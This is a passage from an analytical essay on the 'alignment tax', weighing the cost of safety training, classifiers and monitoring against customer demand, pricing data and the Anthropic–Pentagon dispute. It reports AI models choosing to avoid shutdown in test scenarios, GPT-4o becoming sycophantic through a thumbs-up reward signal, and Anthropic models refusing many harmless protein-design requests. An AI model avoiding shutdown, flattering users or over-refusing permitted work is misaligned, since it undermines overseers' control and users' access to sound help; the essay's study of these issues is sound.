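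This worked well on their tests. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, fell from 13.8 to 0.5 percent, while the school mathematics score barely changed, from 81.7 to 82.0. The largest loss of ability was a 2.9-point drop in Llama 3's score for following instructions. However, none of the tests measured refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, so this method could have the same hidden drawback as the method Fu and colleagues tested.

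The protection also leaves less room for safety training. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe.

Sun and colleagues use a related method. They calculate which changes to the model would affect its performance on a small set of general examples, and remove those changes from each safety update. They repeat the calculation every few steps because the result shifts as the model changes. Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 5.1 points across six general tests after ordinary two-stage safety training, compared with 1.9 points when they used this method, and it was about equally safe.

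The method protects only the skills that the examples represent. Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all its ability to follow instructions, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.5 to 70.6, below the 72.1 it scored with ordinary safety training. The calculation also lengthened training, in one comparison from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so the method lowers the performance tax but raises the development tax. Mixing in general data, which resembles OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

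**Adding examples of well-behaved AI to pre-training.** Pre-training data contains a lot of text about AI, including many stories in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether this text affects how a model behaves. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, about 1 percent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a temptation and acts well.

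They then gave the models scenarios with two options, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45 percent of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9 percent of the time. On scenarios that the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had learned more than the specific answers. Removing most text about AI instead lowered the rate on the main scenarios only to 31 percent.

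The difference persisted after post-training. With a prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 percent. The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49 to 45 percent. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of pre-training, the score fell to 47 percent, and most of the benefit remained. They couldn't afford to repeat the runs, so some of the 2-to-4-point drop may be due to chance.

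Each row of the table compares a model without the safety training being tested to the same kind of model after that training. The figures are averages over each study's own tests, so they can be compared within a row but not between studies.

| Method | Model | Safety failures | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own outputs (Fu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 84.0 → 86.6 |
| Own outputs (Fu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% → 8.8% | 73.0 → 71.8 |
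| Restricted updates (Niu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 3.2% | 58.9 → 59.1 |
| Restricted updates (Niu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 7.7% → 3.1% | 43.6 → 43.0 |
| Restricted updates (Sun and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2% → 12.2% | 56.9 → 55.0 |
| Restricted updates (Sun and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% → 20.0% | 49.3 → 47.9 |
| Examples in pre-training (*Alignment Pretraining*) | 6.9B model | 34% → 9% | 49 → 45 |

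Qwen3-8B's gain in ability is probably not a real negative tax. Its mathematics and science scores all fell slightly, and its average rose only because of two programming tests, including one where its score rose by 10 points. A different method produced almost the same 10-point rise, which suggests that the original model did unusually badly under that test's settings.

### Do the results hold for the largest models?

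None of these training experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far more capable than anything in the table. The evidence on how the tax changes with size is mixed. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the loss from ThinkSafe shrank from 7.4 points on the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.7 on the largest. Sun and colleagues found no such trend. After ordinary safety training, scores for following instructions fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion.

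Most of these benchmarks consist of short questions, while customers now use the best models for work that takes hundreds of steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes would finish a 500-step task 61 percent of the time. If safety training lowered its accuracy to 99.8 percent per step, it would finish only 37 percent of the time. The same drop would barely change its score on a benchmark of short questions.

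*Alignment Pretraining* also tested only what models choose in written scenarios, and models of that size can't carry out the long deceptive plans the scenarios describe. It left out the heavy reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, which might or might not remove the effect. A developer can find out fairly cheaply, without training a large model from scratch, because adding the documents in only the last 1 percent of pre-training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2 percent bad choices after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent).

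The evidence for the classifiers is stronger because Anthropic tested them on a large commercial model with real traffic. InstructGPT's advantage also held at 175 billion parameters. I expect the training methods to help on larger models too, but a developer shouldn't assume a tax of half a point until it has measured one on its own model.

### What stays expensive

Anthropic's classifiers came to add little overhead because dangerous questions about weapons are rare and a probe can usually detect them. Some other safeguards lack one or both of these advantages, and their overhead is harder to measure.

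Monitoring everything that an AI agent does with its tools, such as running code, editing files and sending emails, can be expensive. Whether deleting a folder is what the user wanted or a disaster might depend on an instruction from three hours earlier, so the monitor may need to read a long history to judge one action. If a thorough review costs as much as the action itself, reviewing every action doubles the cost. Reviewing 5.5 percent of actions would add only 5.5 percent, but this requires a cheap check that reliably finds the actions that need it. Delay is also harder to avoid than with chat answers. A classifier can cut off a dangerous answer halfway through, but nobody can unsend an email, so the review has to come before the action.

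Protecting a model's parameters (its "weights") from theft by a foreign state is expensive because it requires isolated computers, trusted hardware, vetted staff and strict limits on who can copy the files. Better algorithms do little to lower these costs, and the limits slow down researchers who work with the model. Customers don't notice any of this in the answers they get. The cost is mostly fixed, so a smaller developer would have to spend a much larger share of its budget than a company with large sales to get the same protection.

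Slower release may be the hardest part of the alignment tax to reduce. A developer can hire more testers and reuse its tools, as OpenAI did when it cut the time for its alignment work from nine months to three, but some evidence takes time to collect however many people work on it. Anthropic tested its new classifiers on live traffic for a month, which didn't delay a launch because Sonnet 4.5 was already on sale. But a developer that wanted a month of trial use before a general release would have to wait, and if its model would otherwise have led the market for four months, it would lose a quarter of that time.

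## Which kinds of safety customers want for themselves

Monitoring an AI agent's actions and protecting a model's weights from theft are both expensive, but only monitoring does much for the customer. A company that lets an agent work in its files wants mistaken deletions caught, and might pay extra for that. The same company gains almost nothing from security that stops a foreign state from stealing the model.

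Catching the deletion is buyer protection. Guarding the weights prevents external harm. The table sorts seven common safeguards by who benefits most.

| Safeguard | Who benefits most | What the buyer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an agent's actions before it deletes files or sends emails | The buyer | Fewer accidents, some delay |
| Stopping an agent from leaking data when it reads a booby-trapped web page | The buyer, and people whose data the buyer holds | Fewer leaks |
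| Training a model to admit that it doesn't know instead of inventing results | The buyer | More reliable answers |
| Training a model not to flatter | The user, in the long run | Less agreeable answers |
| Refusing to make fake intimate images of real people | The people depicted | Some refusals |
| Blocking help with biological and chemical weapons | The public | False positives |
| Protecting the weights from theft | The public and the developer | Nothing, except perhaps the price |

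One safeguard can protect both the customer and other people. A monitor that stops an agent from wrecking its owner's database might also stop it from breaking into another company's computers. But if a cheaper monitor covered only the owner's systems, many buyers would choose that one.

Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, argues that competition already rewards any safety that helps a developer win. Companies don't need a law to make them stop their agents from deleting customers' files. He therefore suggests treating "safety" as the residual left after accounting for performance. Suppose customers rate two models equally, counting accuracy, reliability and everything else they care about, but one is easier to misuse for building a weapon. Its developer would need a reason other than customer demand to fix that.

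When the race is close, developers are most likely to neglect safety work that customers don't notice. Spending a little more on the product might decide which of two level developers wins, so both are tempted to take the money from that work. The same spending would hardly change the chances of a developer that is far ahead.

Buyers don't always want protection for themselves. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only 2 percent of its customers bought them.

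### The case that safety sells

Some people who think safety can pay for itself talk about "alignment windfalls", the opposite of an alignment tax. A windfall is work that a company expects to help with alignment and also to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. The usual example is training from human feedback, which made InstructGPT more popular than GPT-3.

Elicit sells an AI research assistant that splits a research task into small steps, modelled on methods such as the systematic review, so that people can supervise each step. The transparency that makes the system safer is also what its customers pay for, because researchers stake their reputations on what they publish and can't use an answer that merely sounds plausible.

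In *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, makes the broader claim that alignment can improve products. Like Karnofsky, it compares alignment to solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. As evidence, it lists ten papers in which alignment-related techniques made models perform better.

I don't think the list supports much of the claim. Five of the ten papers are about getting more correct answers to mathematics problems, planning tasks or factual questions, which developers would pay for even if they didn't care about safety. Another averages a model's parameters from before and after human-feedback training, which reduces an alignment tax but doesn't turn it into a gain. None of the ten tests a safeguard like Anthropic's weapons classifiers, whose purpose is to withhold something a user has asked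 for. Most of the list therefore falls outside Dafoe's residual.

AE Studio also wants governments to reward companies for alignment work with incentives such as grants or computing credits. A reader objected that companies could claim these rewards by presenting ordinary product development as safety research. That seems likely to me, since officials would struggle to tell the two apart if improving the product counts as a sign of good alignment work.

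### Why businesses buy Claude

If safety attracts customers, Anthropic should be the best evidence of it. Businesses provide about 80 percent of its revenue, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). In April 2026, 34.4 percent of businesses that use Ramp, an expense management service, paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3 percent paid for OpenAI's, as Axios reported in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). This was the first time Anthropic had led in this group. Its share had been about 8 percent a year earlier.

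InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* argues that customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare choose Anthropic partly because of safety. These customers screen suppliers for good governance, it says, and Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it their default choice. InterCapital is an investment firm and wrote the document for investors, and independent surveys of why businesses chose one AI supplier over another are scarce. Even where customers do screen suppliers this way, passing may only get a supplier onto the shortlist.

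These businesses may instead have chosen Claude because it was better at coding. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* attributes much of the growth to Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. InterCapital itself puts Claude's share of businesses' AI coding work at 42 to 54 percent, compared with about 21 percent for OpenAI. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* attributes the growth to engineers and other early adopters who liked Claude and brought it into their companies. By February 2026, Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time.

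Anthropic's revenue has also risen and fallen with the quality of its models. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, an increase of 45 percent over three months. The earlier quarters follow from those figures:

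second quarter: $16.8 billion ÷ 1.45 = $11.6 billion

first quarter: $16.3 billion − $11.6 billion = $4.7 billion

Anthropic's revenue grew by almost 150 percent in the second quarter and by 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to its models losing ground to rivals in practical use, though seasonal effects may have contributed. A reputation for safety changes too slowly to easily explain the swing.

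Complaints from individual users suggest the same thing. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit discussion before and after model releases. Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release that drew an unfavourable reaction. Discussion of a perceived drop in quality grew most, and Anthropic traced part of that drop to a bug. Users also commonly complained about a new weekly usage limit.

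But the two explanations overlap. A coding agent that doesn't delete files or invent test results is both safer and better, so some of the businesses that chose Claude for its quality were also buying protection for themselves. We can't conclude they wanted Anthropic's safeguards against external harm. In the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, each of the four Anthropic models refused at least 32 percent of harmless requests, while the median for other American developers' models was 1.7 percent. Few businesses design proteins, which may be why Anthropic could grow so fast despite such safeguards.

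### When users like the less safe version

Customers may not want protection from flattery, because they may enjoy it even when it is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

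Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the new version liked it. OpenAI sided with the users. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, saw over the weekend that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to block a launch over this kind of behaviour even when users' reactions look good, which will sometimes mean accepting a less popular model.

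A second episode followed in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Some users missed its flattery or had come to think of it as a friend, while others had built their work around it and didn't want to start again.

We can't tell from either episode what most users want, since a few thousand angry people are a tiny part of ChatGPT's audience. An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides better evidence. Participants made decisions with the help of an AI model and then rated the conversation. Those who got a more sycophantic version found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. Participants also chose GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o by 5.6 points, though GPT-5.2 is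 also better in ways unrelated to flattery.

The differences are small, and ratings given right after a conversation can't measure an attachment that builds over months. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can reduce flattery without putting off the average user. The risk is losing a smaller group of attached users, who may be among the most willing to pay. A developer that trains its models on clicks could also end up with flattery that few people would choose if asked.

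### What a public stand cost and earned

Early in 2026, Anthropic's position on safety became front-page news while its product stayed much the same. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei.

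The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one of those laws, which covers sabotage by an adversary. The judge found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith didn't fit that description, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2-1. The second law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic does this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives don't matter. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it dislikes. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse,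 as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Consumers reacted much faster than the courts. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on Saturday, February 28, and Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before. The figures come from Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, an analysis by the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store the same day. Its revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28 percent on Friday and 25 percent on Saturday, which compounds to:

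1.28 × 1.25 = 1.60

That is a 60 percent rise in two days. Some of it would probably have happened anyway. Claude had already climbed from 124th place in late January to sixth by Wednesday, February 25, two days before the president's announcement, and Anthropic had just made it easier to transfer saved information from another chatbot.

OpenAI lost little by comparison. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's, and its daily U.S. users fell only 2 percent from the previous week. 9to5Mac reported that ChatGPT regained first place in the App Store later in March.

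Anthropic's gains seem to have outlasted the news coverage. Visits to Claude's website rose from 288 million in February to 722 million in March, according to *The Inference Bottleneck*. Anthropic's share of the businesses that use Ramp rose by more than 6 percentage points in March. Ramp (2026) notes that customers turn against OpenAI or Anthropic over product updates and billing changes as well as policy positions, so we can't say how much of the March growth came from the dispute.

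The new customers also gave up nothing for Anthropic's principles, since Claude answered their questions as well on Saturday as it had on Thursday. Some of them may have felt that the restrictions protected them personally, because one of the prohibited uses was the surveillance of Americans. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence that they would accept refusals or higher prices to prevent harm to strangers.

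The Pentagon did have to give something up, and it treated the safeguards as a defect. Because of them, it has used a procurement rule to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and it has ordered its own offices to remove Claude. Contractors can't always tell whether the ban covers products such as an accounting tool that runs on Claude, so some may drop Anthropic's products entirely.

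Anthropic's estimates of the damage vary with the audience. In March, it insisted the designation would have little impact on its business, according to Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. It has since said the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A company has reason to reassure customers and to stress its losses in a lawsuit.

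Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that in October the company told prospective shareholders it "may experience material revenue losses", although government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue. The larger danger is to its other sales. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Revenue still more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Anthropic could have lost billions of dollars in sales despite that growth, but nobody knows what it would have earned without the dispute.

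## How much worse or dearer a model users will accept

Some marketplaces for AI models publish both prices and usage, so we can see what buyers do when one model costs more than another.

Leike had no such data in 2022, when he warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a company with a 10 percent performance tax could lose many customers in the long run. The DALL·E 2 example doesn't show how many. To isolate the effect of the restrictions, OpenAI would have had to sell restricted and unrestricted versions side by side at the same price.

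### From a price rise to a market share

A 10 percent tax drives away more customers when they are more sensitive to price. Economists measure this sensitivity by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is −2, a 1 percent price rise cuts sales by about 2 percent.

Suppose two companies sell equally good models at the same price, and each has half the market. One of them adds a safeguard that either raises its price by 10 percent or makes its answers worse by an amount that customers dislike just as much. Economists often predict the new market shares with the logit model, which assumes that customers' tastes differ, so a small disadvantage drives away some of them but not all.

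In this model, the size of a company's elasticity equals customers' underlying sensitivity to price times the share of the market that the company doesn't hold. With an elasticity of −1 and half the market, the sensitivity is:

1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

A 10 percent price rise therefore lowers the product's appeal by:

2 × 0.10 = 0.2

The model converts this gap in appeal into a market share with the exponential function (e is about 2.718):

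1 ÷ (1 + e^0.2) = 1 ÷ 2.22 = 45%

The company's market share falls from 50 to 45 percent, so it loses one customer in ten. The table gives its share for other elasticities and price rises. All the figures are for a market where nobody stops using AI and the rival keeps its price the same.

| Price elasticity | 1% dearer | 10% dearer | 24% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 49.5% | 45% | 38% |
| −2 | 49% | 40% | 28% |
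| −5 | 47.5% | 27% | 8% |

Anthropic's classifiers added about 24 percent to the cost of running its model in 2025 and about 1 percent a year later. If the company had passed all of that on to customers, the reduction would have gained it about 11 points of market share at an elasticity of −1 and 39 points at −5. Leike's warning makes sense in the bottom row, where a company with a 10 percent tax loses almost half its customers, but the same tax has a much smaller effect in the top row.

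### What buyers did in 2025

The best public data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers connect once and can then send requests to hundreds of models. Switching between models there is about as easy as it can be, so an alignment tax should drive away more users there than in most of the market.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Customers took up good new models quickly, and use settled within a few weeks. But they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a programming benchmark (60 percent, compared with 73). This may be partly because Google limited how much developers could use Gemini at first, and programmers may also have liked something about Claude that the benchmark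 didn't measure.

Fradkin left open how demand responds to price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues took up that question in December 2025 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. The effect of price is hard to measure because better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The team got around this by studying open-weight models, which any company with enough chips can host. Several hosts often sell the same model at different prices, so differences in the model's quality can't explain why one host gets more use.

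They had 32,539 daily observations and adjusted for each host's speed, delay and limit on request length. Without adjusting for differences between models, the elasticity was −0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model gave −1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts, is −1.11, with an uncertainty range of about −0.7 to −1.5. That fits the top row of the table and rules out the other two, at least for this market and over short periods.

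Even the top row may exaggerate the loss. The preferred estimate compares hosts with each other on the same day, so a customer who moves counts twice, once as a loss for the old host and once as a gain for the new one. If there were only two hosts, an estimate of −1.11 would leave the more expensive one with about 47 percent of the market. OpenRouter also chooses a host, partly on price, for customers who don't specify one, so some of the measured sensitivity reflects its software's choices rather than customers' own.

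However, these are reactions to price changes from one day to the next. Leike was worried about the long run, and a company may take months to test a cheaper model and move its work over. Nobody has published an elasticity near −5 from this data, but a day-to-day estimate can't rule one out over a year or two.

*State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reports an even lower figure. Across all models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This correlation is not adjusted for quality, so it probably understates customers' sensitivity to price by a wide margin.

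Some safeguards slow a model's responses rather than raise its price. When Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model, a 10 percent longer wait for the first word was associated with roughly 1 to 3 percent less use. If that relationship held for larger changes, a classifier that doubled the wait would reduce a developer's traffic by 9 to 19 percent. Customers seem to mind a delay much less than a price rise of the same percentage.

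The study offers a way to convert lost quality into an equivalent price rise. It compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks. Each extra point was associated with a 3 to 5 percent higher price, depending on the adjustments. By that measure, a safeguard that lowered a model's score by 2 or 3 points would be about as harmful as a 10 percent price rise. The conversion is rough because a price also reflects what the model costs to run.

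Most customers weren't buying the best model in December 2025. About 90 percent of the tokens came from models that scored 60 or lower on the index, while the best model scored more than 70.

**Loyalty.** The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had only about 30 percent of the traffic in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. A developer can therefore lose its lead within months, but it can also win customers back with its next model.

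Existing customers were harder to move than these figures suggest. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly all of the new model's traffic came from Claude 3.5. When xAI launched a fast coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and offered it free in a popular app, it took a large share of the market within a week, but use of Claude 4 Sonnet hardly changed. Most of Grok's traffic seems to have been new work. *State of AI* found that about 40 percent of the customers who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. A developer with a high alignment tax might keep most of its customers for a while and lose out mainly on growth, which would make the damage easy to miss.

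Many businesses also have a second model available. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these firms sent more than 90 percent of their requests to one model, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mainly experimenting with the others. Still, a firm that has already connected a second model can switch to it quickly if the first gets worse.

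**The premium for closed models.** *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret, cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens on OpenRouter in summer 2025, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models scored about 90 percent as well on leading benchmarks, but closed models still handled about 80 percent of the tokens and took about 96 percent of the revenue. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 got far more use.

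Customers were paying for something that prices and benchmarks don't capture. Nagle and Yue suggest that the effort of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models played a part, but can't say how much each contributed. A safety-minded developer can hope to keep a premium that customers pay for trust, but one they pay only because they haven't got around to switching will shrink as soon as they do.

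### The move to cheaper Chinese models

Much of OpenRouter's traffic moved to Chinese models in 2026. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60 percent of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) reports that Chinese models accounted for close to 60 percent of all the platform's tokens, nearly triple their share in January.

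Chinese models had been cheap all along but had only recently become good enough, so price alone can't explain the timing. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, scored within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of agent work and cost about a fifth as much, according to the newsletter article *The Undercut*. *State of AI* had predicted that customers would care more about price as models became closer in quality. Growing trust is an unlikely explanation, since Congress was then investigating American companies for using these models.

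That investigation led to a November report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, which found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption of Chinese models. The committees looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. All three told the committees that they choose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

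Some of these companies knowingly use a weaker model for tasks where it is good enough. DoorDash gives the difficult parts of its code review to an American frontier model and the simpler parts to Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot AI. DoorDash said this worked better and cost less than its previous system, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. Airbnb built a customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap", according to Jones (2026) in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

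Other companies went further. *The Undercut* cites CNBC reports that Lindy, which sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by running 1,200 agents on Chinese models. An executive at the cloud company Vercel told CNBC that businesses now send each task to the cheapest model that meets their quality standard.

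This is poor evidence that buyers would accept a weaker model for the sake of safety. They accepted one because it saved them money, whereas a safeguard can make a model both weaker and more expensive. The three companies' four criteria don't cover harm to outsiders. DoorDash does take precautions, such as treating all the model's output as untrusted, but those protect DoorDash. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee asked whether companies and cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones, so it saw restrictions as part of the problem too.

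The chairmen compare the trend to an earlier one in telecommunications. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. They saved money while much of the risk fell on the country as a whole, just as external harm from AI falls on people other than the model's users.

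**How much revenue moved.** A 60 percent share of tokens is a much smaller share of spending, because Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90 percent less than their American counterparts. Suppose the other 40 percent of tokens went to American models at full price. If Chinese tokens cost 60 percent less, their share of spending would be:

(60 × 0.4) ÷ (60 × 0.4 + 40) = 38%

If they cost 90 percent less, it would be 13 percent. This helps explain how Anthropic's revenue could more than double in the second quarter of 2026 while Chinese models were taking so much of OpenRouter's traffic. The market was growing, and American developers kept much of the best-paid work.

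OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of that market. Nagle and Yue estimated that it handled about 1 percent of API spending on models in 2025. Its customers include many young software companies that watch costs closely, while large businesses often buy directly from a developer or cloud provider. But the House report warns that OpenRouter's figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can also run them on their own computers.

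### What people say they would pay

Researchers can ask users about safety directly in a survey, which they can't do with usage data, but respondents give up nothing by answering. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), respondents said that even a premium subscription worth $200 a month wouldn't persuade them to share personal data with a chatbot. The offer was hypothetical, and the question concerned their own privacy, not harm to strangers.

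Polls about slower but safer AI have a further problem: they ask about a rule for everyone, while a customer chooses only for one person. Take 100 people who can each pay $2 for a safeguard that prevents $10 of harm, spread evenly over all 100. If everyone pays, each person spends $2 and avoids $10 of harm:

(100 × $10) ÷ 100 = $10

Someone who pays for a safer model when no one else does spends $2 and avoids 10 cents of harm, so they can sensibly tell a pollster that all AI companies should put safety first and then buy the cheaper model. Polls of this kind may therefore be a fair guide to support for a law, but they overstate what people will pay voluntarily. Some respondents will also give the answer that sounds responsible, or agree to a delay without picturing how it would affect their own work.

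An experiment with real money avoids much of this. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, asked participants to talk to four chatbots and name the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then picked one chatbot at random and compared the participant's bid for it with a price that didn't depend on the bid. Participants bought the subscription only if they had bid more than the price, and they paid the price rather than their bid, so someone who bid $8 for a chatbot priced at $3 would pay $3. It was therefore best to bid what the subscription was worth to them, because a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a bargain.

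A developer could use the method from *PRISM-X* to test safeguards, which that study didn't cover. It could let people use a model with and without an extra classifier and compare their bids. If they bid an average of $5.00 for a week of use without it and $4.60 with it, the classifier would reduce the product's value to them by 8 percent. That would measure the performance tax in dollars, including the effect of refusals and delays that benchmarks miss. To find out whether people will pay to protect others, the developer would also have to tell some participants what the classifier is for.

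### Tolerance by user and task

Users will pay much more for some tasks than for others. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) and $0.17 for translation. They paid only $0.16 for legal work, so high stakes don't guarantee high prices. The models they used for programming averaged 51 on the intelligence index, compared with 32 for translation.

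*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes independent developers as very sensitive to price, consumers as moderately sensitive and businesses as less sensitive. It gives no measurements. Coinbase and Lindy show that businesses can also be very sensitive to price when the work is routine.

If a business sends each task to the cheapest model that meets its standard, whether the alignment tax lowers quality or raises the price matters as much as its size. On an easy task, a model whose safeguards make its answers slightly worse still meets the standard and keeps the work, but even a small price rise can lose that work to a rival. On difficult programming, the customer may accept the price rise but leave over the drop in quality.

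Refusals affect demand differently from lower quality or higher prices. If a customer has a second model, it can send that model only the requests the first one refuses, and the first model's developer loses little. But no discount will keep a customer whose main work is blocked, and an average elasticity doesn't describe such cases.

The entries in the table are judgements based on the usage data and the companies' own accounts. Those for consumers and for refused tasks are the least well supported.

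| User and task | Will pay more? | Will accept a weaker model? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and small developers | Rarely | Often | Heavy use of cheap models in *State of AI* |
| Translation and trivia | Rarely | Yes | Low scores of the models used, in Demirer and colleagues |
| Routine business work, such as customer service | Rarely, once a cheap model is good enough | Yes, down to a fixed standard | Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash |
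| Difficult programming | Often | Rarely | High scores of the models used; DoorDash's split |
| Finance, health and academic work | Often | Probably not | High prices paid for small volumes in *State of AI* |
| Firms with software built around one model | Yes, for some months | For a while | 40% of early Claude 4 Sonnet customers remained after five months |
| Consumers with a subscription | Unclear | Unclear | *AI Token Futures Market* assumes moderate sensitivity to price |
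| Anyone whose main task the model refuses | No | Yes, if the weaker model will do the task | Inferred from how easily firms can add a second model |

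## Claude Fable 5: a leading model released with heavy safeguards

OpenRouter's traffic shows how buyers react to price differences between models, but it provides little evidence of how they react to heavy safeguards. The release of Claude Fable 5 comes closer to testing that. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, it was the strongest model available to the public and one of the most expensive, and its safeguards sent most biology questions and many computer security questions to a weaker model.

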